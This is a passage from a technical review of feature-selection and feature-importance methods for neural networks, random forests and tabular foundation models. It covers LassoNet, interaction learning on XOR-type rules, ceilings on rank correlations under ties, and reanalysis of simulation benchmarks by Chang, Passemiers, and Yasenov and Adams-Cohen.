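where g is an ordinary network. Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ·(|b1| + … + |bp|), under the constraint that every first-layer weight attached to input j is at most M·|b_j| in size. If b_j reaches zero, input j loses its hidden-layer connections too. With M = 0 the method is exactly LASSO, and as M grows without limit it becomes an ordinary network.

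LassoNet finds the order in which inputs drop out without hundreds of separate runs. It first trains the full network with no penalty, then raises the penalty λ by a small factor at a time, continuing from the current weights, until no inputs remain. The whole path takes about as much computation as training one network. Lemhadri and colleagues found that training in the usual LASSO direction, from few inputs to many, got stuck in solutions that predicted new data badly.

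They also ran a partial test against a known answer by adding 13 columns of random noise to the 13 features of the Boston housing data. Test error was lowest with 13 inputs, 12 of which were original features.

The constraint suits rules in which each input has some linear effect. In "Interaction" no b_j improves the prediction, yet b_j must be nonzero before the hidden layers can use x_j, and those layers must then cancel the unwanted linear term. The penalty still applies to b_j, but nothing limits the later layers, so in principle they can amplify a tiny first layer and make the penalty arbitrarily small. This is a weaker form of the free scale in Deep Feature Selection.

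### Other recent designs

Wojtas and Chen use two networks. The first makes predictions from random subsets of inputs of a fixed size, and the second learns to predict the first one's loss from which inputs are in the subset. They rank the inputs by how strongly the second network's estimate responds to each one. They tested the method on three synthetic rules with ten inputs and 512 training samples. Each rule has at most four relevant inputs, but the subset size was five, so even the best possible subset included at least one irrelevant input.

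*MINERVA* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate the mutual information between a set of inputs and the outcome. In its synthetic test, the outcome is a transformation of some continuous inputs, and the choice of transformation depends on whether two discrete inputs are equal. As in XOR, a method has to consider the two discrete inputs together. *MINERVA* was the only method in the comparison to select exactly the right inputs.

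### When training never finds the rule

Like the zero and shuffle tests, the trained switches can only reflect what the network learned. This limitation matters most when inputs are useful only in combination.

Guo and Barbu (2020), in *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, measured how often training a network with one hidden layer fails on such a rule. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and a sample is positive when the product of the first k inputs is positive, for k = 3, 4 or 5. Any group of fewer than k inputs is independent of the label, so training gets no useful signal from a partly correct combination.

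Networks given only the relevant inputs and 1,000 samples fitted the training data well with 64 hidden units for k = 3 and 128 for k = 4 and 5. Different random starting weights still led to clearly different final losses on the same data. Training had stopped in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the loss even though much better solutions exist.

Guo and Barbu then added irrelevant inputs and measured the average number of random starts needed for a good fit, which they defined as a training AUC of at least 0.95. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random positive sample above a random negative one. With 3,000 samples and 20 hidden units, the number of starts needed grew faster than exponentially with the number of inputs. They concluded that learning these rules is impractical with hundreds of irrelevant inputs. With 200 inputs, there are 1.3 million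 possible triples and 2.5 billion possible groups of five (calculated here).

Making the network wider did not solve the problem. As the number of hidden units rose, the training AUC reached 1.0, but the AUC on new data soon levelled off. A network like this has memorised its samples, so its ranking will include some irrelevant inputs among the important ones. Even with only 15 inputs in total, the AUC on new data never matched that of networks trained on the relevant inputs alone.

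Selecting inputs by pruning during training can help with this. Guo and Barbu started with 1,024 hidden units, cut them to 128 as training went on, and later removed the inputs with the smallest first-layer weights. Before each comparison they rescaled every hidden unit's weights to the same length, because scale can shift between layers without changing the network's output. With 15 inputs, the resulting network usually predicted new data better than one trained from the start on the true inputs. The researcher has to specify how many inputs to keep.

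Two-way XOR is much easier, and Guo and Barbu left it out as too simple. A method's success on two-way XOR is therefore weak evidence that it will work on rules that combine three or more inputs.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by selecting inputs without gradient descent in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*. For independent standard normal inputs, their method fills a table with the average of y·x_i·x_j for every pair of inputs and finds the inputs that dominate its main patterns. A marginal test on the 780 products uses the same averages. In "Interaction" they are q for each true pair and 0 elsewhere. In "No Interaction" they are all 0, so the method would miss every relevant input (calculated here). The method's guarantee does not cover such rules, because it assumes that the outcome curves in response to the inputs.

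### Checking the network before its ranking

A model that ignores an input has a loss at least that input's conditional importance above the best possible loss. A network must therefore be using every input whose conditional importance exceeds the gap between its held-out loss and the best possible loss. The table applies this to the two simulations (calculated for this report).

| Held-out squared loss above the best possible | Inputs certainly in use, "No Interaction" | Pairs certainly in use, "Interaction" |
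|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x1 to x6 | strongest 3 of 10 |
| 0.1 | x1 to x14 | strongest 7 of 10 |
| 0.01 | x1 to x18 | strongest 9 of 10 |

An input the network uses can still be ranked wrongly, but one outside this range may be missing from the ranking because the network never learned it.

With 2,000 held-out samples of "No Interaction", the loss has a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to measure a gap of 0.01. The tester can avoid this noise by drawing new inputs, computing the best prediction for each from the rule, and averaging the squared difference between that prediction and the network's. This average estimates the gap, and drawing more inputs makes it as precise as needed. If the gap is large, the tester should retrain with other starting weights, more data or fewer input features before blaming the ranking method.

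## Scoring a ranking against the truth

A simulation provides the correct answer, but a tester still needs to score how well a ranking matches it. Some measures count the true features at the top of the list, others compare the whole order, and others compare the sizes of the scores. On several measures, a random ranking scores above 0 or the best possible score is below 1, so a raw score can mislead.

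### Counting true features near the top

Passemiers and colleagues measure the share of the p true features that appear in the first p places of a ranking, and the share that appear in the first 2p places. With m features in total, a random ranking averages p/m on the first measure and 2p/m on the second. On XOR, which has two true features, chance on the first measure is 25% with 8 features and 0.1% with 2,048, so a score of 50% is twice chance with 8 features and about 500 times chance with 2,048. On RING+XOR, which has four true features, the second measure is always 100% with 8 features, because the first 2p places are the whole list.

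With two true features, a single run can score only 0, 50 or 100%. An average of 50% could mean that every run found one feature or that half the runs found both. This matters on XOR because neither feature is useful without the other. Reporting how often a method finds the complete set would distinguish the two cases.

The F1 score compares a selected set with the true set:

F1 = 2 × (true features selected) / (features selected + true features).

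Yasenov and Adams-Cohen always select as many top-ranked features as there are true ones, so F1 equals the share of selected features that are true. This gives every method the number of features that matter, which users of real data don't know.

Elastic net's 37% on interaction data is close to chance, since a random ranking would average 35% (calculated here). In nine of the twelve settings, 30% of the scored features were active, and the share rose to 50% in the other three, where Yasenov and Adams-Cohen skipped most null features to save computing time.

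F1 also gives every true feature equal weight. On "No Interaction", missing x20, whose importance is 0.0025, lowers F1 as much as missing x1, whose importance is 1. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) explains why the top of the list should be scored separately. Genetic studies often identify hundreds of variants linked to a disease, but laboratories can usually afford to test only a few dozen.

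Bugata and Drotár use an index of success that is meant to penalise irrelevant selections too:

(share of true features selected) − α × (share of irrelevant features selected),

where α is 1/2 or the ratio of true to irrelevant features, whichever is smaller. Their XOR data have 2 true features out of 500, and each method selects 15. Selecting both true features along with 13 irrelevant ones costs only 0.0001 (calculated here), so in practice the index is just the share of true features in the first 15 places.

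F1 is undefined when the true set is empty, as it is for marginal importance in a pure interaction. In that case, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen sum the absolute values of the estimated scores and divide by the variance of the outcome, and the correct result is 0.

### Comparing the whole order

The Spearman correlation compares the true ranks with the estimated ones. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

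where d is the distance between a feature's estimated and true ranks and n is the number of features. Kendall's tau works on pairs of features. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order.

Spearman's correlation squares the difference between each feature's true and estimated rank, so one large error lowers it more than it lowers Kendall's tau, and many small errors lower it less. If a method ranks ten features correctly except that it puts the most important one last, Spearman gives 0.45 and Kendall 0.60. If it instead swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, Spearman gives 0.94 and Kendall 0.78 (calculated here). Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list, so putting the least important feature first lowers each score exactly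 as much as putting the most important one last.

A rank correlation is undefined if either list gives every feature the same value, so 288 of the 600 elastic-net runs on interaction data have none. In 262 of them, the model gave every feature a score of zero. In the other 26, some scores were not zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave null features out of the rank comparison, so the model must have used only null features in those runs. The average rank correlation covers the remaining 312 runs and leaves out the most complete failures. Counting each undefined run as 0, the average score of a random ranking, would include them.

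### The highest score that ties allow

In "No Interaction", all 20 null features have the same true importance, 0. Spearman gives tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, so each null has a true rank of 30.5. A method that estimates scores from data almost never gives two nulls exactly the same score, so its ranks run from 1 to 40 without ties. Its score therefore stays below 1 even if it makes no mistakes. The maximum follows in four steps (calculated here):

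1. The squared deviations of the ranks 1 to n from their mean add up to n(n² − 1)/12, which is 5,330 for n = 40.
2. A tied block of t features reduces that sum by t(t² − 1)/12. The 20 nulls reduce it by 665, which leaves 4,665 for the true ranks.
3. If the method makes no mistakes, its ranks for the nulls average 30.5, and its other ranks equal the true ones. The products of the two sets of deviations then also add up to 4,665.
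4. The correlation is 4,665 / √(4,665 × 5,330) = √(4,665/5,330) = 0.936.

"Interaction" also has ten tied pairs, each of which reduces the sum by another 0.5. Kendall's tau-b, the version of tau for tied data, divides by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two lists. Its maximum is the square root of the share of pairs untied in the truth. The table gives this maximum, calculated for this report, for each set of features that Chang and colleagues scored.

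| Data | Features scored | Highest Spearman | Highest Kendall tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Interaction" | All 40 | 0.936 | 0.870 |
| | 20 informative | 1 | 1 |
| | Top five | 1 | 1 |
| "Interaction" | All 40 | 0.935 | 0.862 |
| | 20 informative | 0.996 | 0.973 |
| | Top five | 0.949 | 0.894 |

The published results include a score of 0.933 on all 40 features, which is nearly perfect. Ranking one null feature above the weakest informative one lowers a perfect score by about the same amount.

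The highest possible Spearman correlation falls as the share of null features grows. In Katakam's linear task, 15 of the 20 true values are 0 for every sample, so the maximum is 0.761 (calculated here). The best method scored 0.707, which is close to that maximum.

The limit disappears if the method ties the null features too. A zero test on the exact rule gives all 20 nulls a score of exactly 0. Software that averages tied ranks would then return 1 for a perfect ranking, while software that numbers the sorted columns would return 0.936, so two papers can report different scores for the same result.

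### Separating nulls and ordering the rest

A score over all 40 features depends on how well a ranking places informative features above nulls and how well it orders the informative ones. The first counts for much more. On "No Interaction", a ranking that places all 20 informative features above all 20 nulls but orders the informative ones at random averages 0.80. Ordering them correctly adds only 0.13 (calculated here).

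Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave null features out of their rank scores for this reason, since 60% of their features are null. But a score that excludes nulls doesn't penalize a ranking for placing them at the top. A ranking that puts 20 nulls first and then the informative features in perfect order would score 1. Chang and colleagues' scores on the 20 informative features and on the top five have the same problem.

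Reporting two numbers avoids both problems. The AUC measures how often an informative feature ranks above a null one, and a Spearman correlation among the informative features measures how closely their order matches the true order. A high score on one does not make up for a low score on the other.

### Errors in the size of the scores

Two methods can rank features in the same order but assign them very different amounts of importance. To measure this difference, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide every score by the sum of the absolute scores, do the same for the true values, and take the square root of the average squared difference. Rescaling removes constant factors, so a shuffle test that returns exactly twice the conditional importance has no error. The measure is undefined if all the estimated scores or all the true values are zero.

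A small value of this error can be uninformative. On "No Interaction", giving all 40 features the same score gives an error of only 0.040, because the error is averaged over many features whose true share is 0 or close to it. Scoring each feature by the size of its ideal coefficient, q_d, instead of its importance, q_d², ranks the features perfectly but has an error of 0.013 (calculated here). A tester should report the error of equal scores alongside the method's own.

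### The 2017 scores read against their limits

In *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, Chang and colleagues report Spearman correlations averaged over five folds. The table shows the scores of the one-feature and linear methods on "No Interaction". The correlation for a random ranking has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n features.

| | All 40 features | 20 informative features | Top five |
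|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible | 0.936 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal test | 0.902 | 0.995 | 0.860 |
| LASSO | 0.101 | 0.997 | 0.860 |
| Elastic net | 0.229 | 0.997 | 0.860 |
| Standard deviation of a random ranking | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The marginal test's 0.902 is close to the maximum. If x20 alone fell below all 20 nulls, the score would be 0.893 (calculated here), so one feature ranked low by chance could account for almost all of the shortfall.

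On "Interaction", the marginal test and LASSO scored near zero. Even LASSO's 0.190 on the top five is within one standard deviation of a random ranking's score, so it is not evidence that LASSO found part of the interaction.

Chang and colleagues conclude that Dropout Feature Ranking, the zero test and the shuffle test capture the interactions well, and that the random forest is worse at ordering the more important features. Three of the published scores on the top five features of "Interaction" are 0.949, the maximum. Each score is an average over five folds, which can reach the maximum only if every fold does, so these three rankings had no errors among the top five features in any fold. These scores therefore can't be used to tell which of the three is best. Separating them would take smaller samples, weaker pairs or more null features.

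### The LASSO score of 0.101

LASSO should have scored about 0.9 on all 40 features, as the marginal test did, because soft-thresholding makes the two methods nearly equivalent on uncorrelated inputs.

LASSO ordered the informative features almost perfectly, so its low score must come from null features ranked too high. Moving one null from below all the informative features to above them lowers the score by 0.080. LASSO's score of 0.101 therefore corresponds to about ten of the 20 nulls at the top, and elastic net's 0.229 to about nine. Mixing the nulls at random among correctly ordered informative features would also fit these scores, because it gives an average score of 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.15 (all calculated here).

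LASSO itself probably didn't produce such a list, because with this much data null features can outrank only the weakest informative ones. The more likely cause is the step that assigned ranks from the order in which coefficients reach zero. A feature whose coefficient was zero at every penalty tried has no place in that order, and code that records a 0 for it could rank it first instead of last. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and the published description of the method doesn't confirm it or rule it out.

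Chang and colleagues instead attribute LASSO's poor results to correlated inputs and to the limits of a linear model. Neither explains this score, because the inputs of "No Interaction" are independent and its best predictor is linear.

An earlier version of the paper did test correlated features. It used 60 null features and 40 informative ones, whose average difference between two classes grew in equal steps from x1 to x40. With 1,000 samples, Chang and colleagues raised the correlation among the informative features from 0 to 0.9. LASSO ranked these features poorly, which the researchers attributed to its tendency to pick one feature from a correlated group.

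LASSO also scored lower partly because it estimates something other than marginal importance, which the answer key used to rank the features, ordering them by their class differences. Once the correlation reaches 0.5, the best linear classifier gives x1 almost as much weight as x40, with the opposite sign, and gives x20 almost none (calculated here). Although x1 carries little information about the class, subtracting it removes variation that all 40 features share. A method that recovered conditional importance perfectly would therefore score about 0 for its ranking of the 40 features.

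### Why folds understate the uncertainty

Any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their samples, so a score varies less across folds than it would across fresh training sets. For a score that averages over the training samples, such as a covariance, a tester can calculate the effect exactly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score across fresh training sets of 8,000 samples.

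1. Two folds' scores have a correlation of 0.75, because of the samples they share.
2. The variance between folds is then only (1 − 0.75)·σ², so the visible spread is σ/2.
3. Dividing that spread by √5 gives an apparent standard error of 0.22σ for the average of the five folds.
4. The true standard deviation of that average is σ·√[(1 + 4 × 0.75)/5] = 0.89σ.

The usual error bar is therefore four times too small (calculated here). The calculation is less exact for a Spearman correlation, which depends on many scores at once, but the usual error bar is too small there as well.

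The top-five scores on "No Interaction" may show this effect. A score of 0.860 means a total loss of 0.70 over five folds, which equals seven swaps of neighbouring features. In a dataset of 8,000 samples, each of the four neighbouring pairs should swap about one time in six, so five independent datasets would produce about three swaps and seldom as many as seven. Five overlapping folds can easily produce seven, because a chance swap in the full dataset tends to recur in most of them. The marginal test, LASSO and elastic net all scored 0.860, probably because they ranked the same unlucky sample.

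The earlier version of the paper drew fresh datasets instead, but only five at each sample size, which is still few. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that even their 50 datasets are too few to detect every small difference. For their Shapley rankings, the standard error of the average Spearman correlation was typically 0.026, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.19 between datasets. Showing that two methods differ by 0.02 would take about 700 datasets for each method if the two used different data (calculated here). Running both methods on the same datasets and averaging the differences usually takes far fewer, because an unusual dataset tends to affect both methods similarly.

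### Datasets and training seeds

A network's random starting weights are a second source of variation. Chang and colleagues ran their method on the hospital records with five random seeds and got similar keep probabilities for every feature. This shows that the method is stable on that dataset, but it might rank the features differently on new patients.

If a tester draws D datasets and trains S networks on each, the variance of the average score is

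V_data/D + V_seed/(D·S),

where V_data is the variance between datasets and V_seed is the variance between training runs on the same data. More seeds reduce only the second term. Suppose the two variances are equal and the budget allows 20 networks. Training all 20 on one dataset gives a variance of 1.05·V_data, while training one network on each of 20 datasets gives 0.10·V_data (calculated here). Most of the budget should therefore go to new datasets. Two or three seeds on a few of them are still worth the cost, because they show whether an unstable ranking comes from the data or from the training.

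### A random ranking and an ideal predictor

A tester can give any score a baseline by also computing it for many random rankings on the same data. This estimates the chance level and its spread without a formula, which helps when the formula is awkward, such as when the design leaves some null features unscored.

The second is the ideal predictor, scored with the same test and evaluation samples as the trained network. If both rankings score badly, the problem is in the test or the evaluation samples, not the network.

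Even the ideal predictor can rank features wrongly on a finite sample. On "No Interaction", the zero test gives every null feature a score of exactly 0, while x20's score averages 0.0025 and varies with sampling noise. With 10,000 evaluation samples, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0018, and x20 scores below zero in about 9% of datasets, which ranks it below all 20 nulls. With 2,000 samples, this happens in about 27% of datasets (calculated here). No network could reliably rank x20 correctly under this test with so few evaluation samples, so a tester who sees this error should collect more evaluation samples before changing the network.

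## What the large comparisons found

Two later simulation studies cover many more settings than the two datasets from 2017. In 2024, Passemiers and colleagues tested about 20 ranking methods on rules hidden among up to 2,048 features and found that random forests performed far better than most neural networks. Chang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen kept the importance procedure fixed and varied the prediction model.

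### Twenty methods and up to 2,048 features

Passemiers and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each dataset and compared 21 rankings of four types:

- A random forest of 500 trees with default settings, ranked by impurity importance and by TreeSHAP, which averages the size of each feature's Shapley values over the forest's predictions.
- Three filters that need no prediction model: mutual information, mRMR and Relief, which compares each sample with its nearest neighbours.
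- A network with two hidden layers of 16 units, and ten ways of ranking its inputs. One is the saliency map, the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Two others are versions of the zero and shuffle tests that average the change in the network's output instead of the rise in its loss.
- Five network designs that select features during training: LassoNet, CancelOut (in two versions), FSNet, Concrete Autoencoder and DeepPINK.

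The table shows the percentage of the p relevant features that each method placed in the first p positions. Except in the DAG column, the scores are averages over all dataset sizes. At the smallest size, every feature is relevant, so any ranking scores 100%. A random ranking averages 18% to 25% across all sizes (calculated for this report). The DAG dataset is built from a network of causes and effects, and is scored on the seven features that cause the outcome.

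| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| TreeSHAP | 100 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 28.6 |
| mRMR | 100 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| Relief | 40.2 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 14.3 |
| CancelOut (better version) | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 16.7 |
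| Zero test on the network | 29.5 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 53.3 | 14.3 |
| Shuffle test on the network | 30.3 | 57.6 | 33.3 | 52.5 | 11.9 |
| Saliency map | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 | 14.3 |
| FSNet | 20.5 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 | 0 |
| Random ranking | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 | – |

On RING, the forest and mRMR found both relevant features even among 2,048, and mutual information found them among up to 1,024. With more than 32 features, the networks' predictions were close to random guesses, so the networks' low scores reflect failed training more than faulty ranking methods.

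On XOR, LassoNet found both features in every dataset of up to 512 features. Its average of 81.8% equals 9 of the 11 dataset sizes, so it must have found neither feature at 1,024 and 2,048 (calculated here). Its design suggests it would do worse, because neither XOR feature has a linear effect. The forest's average of 54.5% equals 6 of the 11 sizes, which would fit success up to 64 features and failure beyond. The zero and shuffle tests on the network scored slightly higher than the forest. Most methods got much worse from 128 features on, and mRMR and mutual information did no better than chance at any size.

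The forest failed on XOR alone but still found more than 80% of the relevant features in RING+XOR at 2,048 features. The likely reason is the leak described earlier, where the stricter thresholds make each XOR feature weakly informative on its own. mRMR's score of 81.7% supports this, because mRMR can't detect interactions. A method that always found the two RING features but could only guess at the XOR pair would average about 58% (calculated here).

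On this dataset, mRMR scored 82% and plain mutual information 40%, probably because the two used different estimates of mutual information. When features are independent, mRMR's penalty for overlap hardly changes the order, so both methods rank by mutual information. But Passemiers and colleagues estimated mutual information with 20 bins for mRMR and with scikit-learn's nearest-neighbour method for the plain version.

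No method did well on DAG. Most found one of the seven causal features, a score of 14.3%. The forest predicted the outcome best, with an AUC of 0.75, and TreeSHAP found two of the seven. Passemiers and colleagues conclude that no method clearly separated causes from features that merely correlate with the outcome. They did not test leave-one-out refitting or conditional permutation, which should in principle give zero to a feature linked to the outcome only through a measured common cause.

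### Why the networks failed

Passemiers and colleagues trained their network on random features, without the usual early stopping. With 64 features it fitted all 1,000 labels, although the features carried no information about them. At that size the network has 1,329 weights, more than one per sample, and at 2,048 features it has about 33,000 (calculated here from their formula). LassoNet did not fit the labels even at 2,048 features. Passemiers and colleagues attribute this to LassoNet's built-in cross-validation, which chooses how many features to keep based on the error on unseen samples.

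The study also tested whether better settings would improve the ordinary network. An automatic search had 12 hours per dataset to choose the number of layers, their width, the learning rate, the dropout rate and several other settings. The best networks still reached an AUC of only about 0.57 on RING and 0.58 on XOR, where 0.5 is guessing. The study's 2023 preprint used a weight penalty 1,000 times stronger and found the same weakness in networks.

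A tree handles null features better than a dense network does because it tests one feature at a time, so each extra null is one more candidate that might be chosen for a split by chance. In the network, each extra null adds 16 weights, and training can use all the added weights at once to memorise the labels.

### Real data and later tests

Passemiers and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 existing datasets where the relevant features aren't known. They kept each method's top features and measured how well a random forest predicted from them. Random forest importance had the best average rank, 6.3 out of 21, followed by LassoNet at 7.2. mRMR had done well in the simulations but averaged only 14.4 here.

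These ranks may favour features selected by a forest, because a forest also made the final predictions. Any method that ran for more than three days on a dataset got the lowest rank there, which happened to mRMR twice. The methods scored almost the same on most datasets, but not on MADELON, which has 20 relevant features. There the forest's features scored 0.965 and LassoNet's 0.950, against 0.643 for mRMR and 0.606 for the shuffle test on a network.

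Later studies on other datasets repeat parts of this pattern. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* supports the finding that networks can handle XOR when there are few null features. On its XOR data, every method compared, including a zero test, found both relevant features in every fold. The data have 50 binary features and ten samples per feature, close to the point where the methods of Passemiers and colleagues began to fail. Binary features also make the task easier, because the two relevant ones have only four combinations of values, each of which appears in about 100 of the 400 training samples.

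*A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection* covers simulations and several kinds of genetic data, with the networks tuned automatically. Two newer designs that select features during training, EAR-FS and GRACES, did best. Methods that explain an already trained network, including a zero test, were less useful for choosing features. Classical methods remained competitive when few features mattered and their effects were nearly linear.

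In *SelectArena*, the largest recent comparison on real data, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) ran 15 selection methods on 71 datasets and passed the selected features to five prediction models. Random forest importance, single decision trees, elastic net and LASSO led to the best predictions. The F-test was among the fastest methods and among the best at rejecting added noise columns. None of the 15 methods ranks features with a trained neural network, so the results can't settle the dispute about networks. The good results for LASSO and the F-test suggest that useful features in real tables usually have some effect of their own, which XOR features lack.

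### Six models under one importance procedure

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and with elastic net. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many other tables. It receives the labelled samples as context and predicts new rows without changing its weights. Refitting without a feature therefore means deleting a column from the context, so the comparison has no added noise from a new training run.

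The 48 scenarios combine 200 or 1,000 samples, 10 or 50 features, three levels of correlation within pairs (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four rules. The rules are:

- a sum of linear terms,
- a sum of terms that count only when they are positive,
- a sum of mixed shapes, such as squares and sine waves,
- a sum of products of independent features.

Each scenario has 50 fresh datasets. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen applied the same three procedures to every model: fitting one feature at a time, leave-one-out refitting, and SAGE, which estimates Shapley importance from a single fitted model. They didn't use scores specific to one type of model, such as impurity importance.

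The table gives the results for leave-one-out refitting. As before, for F1 each method selects as many features as there are active ones, and the Spearman rank correlation excludes the null features.

| Model | F1, linear | F1, mixed shapes | F1, products only | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, mixed shapes | Rank correlation, products only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.977 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.922 | 0.809 | 0.734 |
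| TabICLv2 | 0.985 | 0.912 | 0.815 | 0.927 | 0.823 | 0.755 |
| XGBoost | 0.939 | 0.903 | 0.789 | 0.881 | 0.754 | 0.651 |
| LightGBM | 0.954 | 0.907 | 0.805 | 0.899 | 0.743 | 0.683 |
| CatBoost | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.899 | 0.779 | 0.710 |
| Elastic net | 0.995 | 0.517 | 0.365 | 0.931 | 0.210 | −0.079 |

Elastic net was the best model on linear rules but failed on products, where its F1 was about the same as a random ranking's. The other five models had F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.83 on products. The foundation models ranked the features somewhat better than the boosted trees on every rule. They were also slightly better at finding the set of active features on linear rules, but had no clear advantage in finding it on mixed shapes or products.

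Their predictions differed much more. On products, TabPFN-3 explained about 73% of the variance that a perfect model would, CatBoost 50% and XGBoost 31%, while elastic net did no better than predicting the mean (calculated here from their prediction errors). Yet XGBoost's F1 was only 0.03 below TabPFN-3's. Evidently, leaving out one of an interaction's features raises the loss measurably even when the model has learned only part of that interaction. Prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how well a model selects features, except when the model has learned nothing.

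The foundation models had their largest advantage when predicting from one feature at a time. On mixed shapes, their F1 was 0.94 and 0.91, against 0.77 to 0.85 for the boosted trees. On products, where every single-feature score should be zero, the absolute scores added up to 0.07 times the outcome's variance for TabPFN-3 and 6.5 times for XGBoost. Over an average of 30 features, XGBoost's error was roughly a fifth of the outcome's variance per feature (calculated here).

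Yasenov and Adams-Cohen suspect that their procedure caused part of this gap. They tuned each boosted-tree model once, on all the features, and reused the settings and the number of trees for every refit. A number of trees that suits 50 features can overfit so badly on one that the refitted model predicts worse than simply predicting the mean. The foundation models have no such settings to reuse. The F1 scores of the two groups were much closer under leave-one-out refitting, which fits this explanation because removing only one feature leaves the old settings nearly right. It doesn't explain why the foundation models also predicted better from the full set of features, for which the trees had been tuned.

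The boosted trees were ahead in the scenarios with 1,000 samples, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and only products. Their average F1 there was 0.75, against 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2. With SAGE, which was run only on 10 features, the boosted trees and foundation models were again close, with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.96 on products, while elastic net scored 0.36.

Comparisons that give every method the correct number of features don't test whether a method can choose a cutoff, and a method that ranks features well may still choose a poor one. *MinShap* (2026) applied leave-one-out refitting to an ordinary trained network with ten features, five of them relevant, and 1,000 samples, without specifying how many features to select. The procedure's false-positive rate was higher than if each feature had been selected by coin flip, although its F1 was similar to that of the best methods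 on two of the four rules.

### Why the 2017 and 2024 studies disagree

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Chang and colleagues' comparison on the products of "Interaction", the forest scored 0.904 for all 40 features, the zero test 0.910 and the shuffle test 0.900, out of a possible 0.935. Their case against the forest is based on the top five features, where it scored 0.885 with a standard deviation of 0.141, while Dropout Feature Ranking, the zero test and the shuffle test scored the maximum of 0.949. Deep Feature Selection, which also ranks features with a network, scored 0.453.

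Only one combination of fold scores gives that mean and standard deviation (calculated for this report). The forest ranked the top five features correctly in four folds. In the fifth, it placed x5 above x3 and x4, which gives a score of 0.632. A mistake in one fold is weak evidence that forests fail to capture interactions, particularly since the folds share most of their samples.

The differences in the 2024 study are too large to be chance, and three features of its design explain most of them.

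Chang and colleagues (2017) had 250 samples per feature and a network with about 2,500 weights, or about three training samples per weight, which was enough data for the network to learn the products. At 2,048 features, Passemiers and colleagues (2024) had about 0.5 samples per feature and roughly 50 weights per training sample (calculated here), which was enough weights for the network to memorise the labels.

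Half of the features in "Interaction" are relevant, compared with only about one in 1,000 in RING and XOR at full size, so useful splits and weights are much rarer in those two.

Forests beat networks by a wide margin when single features are nonlinearly related to the outcome, as in RING. On pure XOR, the shuffle test on a network did about as well as the forest, and LassoNet did much better. The 2024 study therefore doesn't reverse the 2017 finding for interactions.

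Networks can also rank features poorly on small tables. Wojtas and Chen had about 50 samples per feature in their synthetic tests. The forest found every relevant feature in every fold of all three tasks, including a four-class version of XOR. Averaged input gradients, a network-based ranking similar to a saliency map, missed some on two of the three. Passemiers and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, so their result would need a new test before being applied to foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested foundation models only up to 50 features. In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, a test with 100 features and 3,000 samples, the same ranking layer placed 91% of the 30 relevant features in its top 30 when attached to an ordinary network and 97% when attached to TabPFN, an earlier foundation model.

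### What each baseline detects

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Leave-one-out refitting has no row because Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did not test it with more than 50 features. The elastic-net results include correlated features, while most of the others come from independent features.

| Baseline | Linear effects | Nonlinear effects of single features | Interactions, up to 50 features | Interactions, 100 features or more |
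|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes. Rank correlation of 0.995 in Chang and colleagues | No. 2% of selected features relevant in Athanasakis and colleagues | No. Rank correlation of −0.04 in Chang and colleagues | No. 10% of selected features relevant in Athanasakis and colleagues |
| Mutual information | Yes. 0.36 for a linear feature and 0 for a null in scikit-learn's example | Yes. Both RING features among 1,024 in Passemiers and colleagues | No. Chance level on XOR in Passemiers and colleagues | No. Chance level on XOR in Passemiers and colleagues |
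| LASSO or elastic net | Yes. F1 of 0.995 in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen | Partly. F1 of 0.517 in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen | No. F1 of 0.365, near chance, in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen | No. 13% of relevant features found in Athanasakis and colleagues |
| Random-forest impurity importance | Yes. Rank correlation of 0.996 in Chang and colleagues | Yes. Both RING features among 2,048 in Passemiers and colleagues | Yes. 0.904 of a possible 0.935 in Chang and colleagues | No. Detection near zero in Winham and colleagues |
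| Zero and shuffle tests on a trained network | Yes. Rank correlations of 0.998 and 0.997 in Chang and colleagues | Only with few nulls. Networks near chance beyond 32 features in Passemiers and colleagues | Yes. The maximum score on the top five in Chang and colleagues | Rarely. Sharp losses from 128 features in Passemiers and colleagues |

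## Checking a ranking when the truth is unknown

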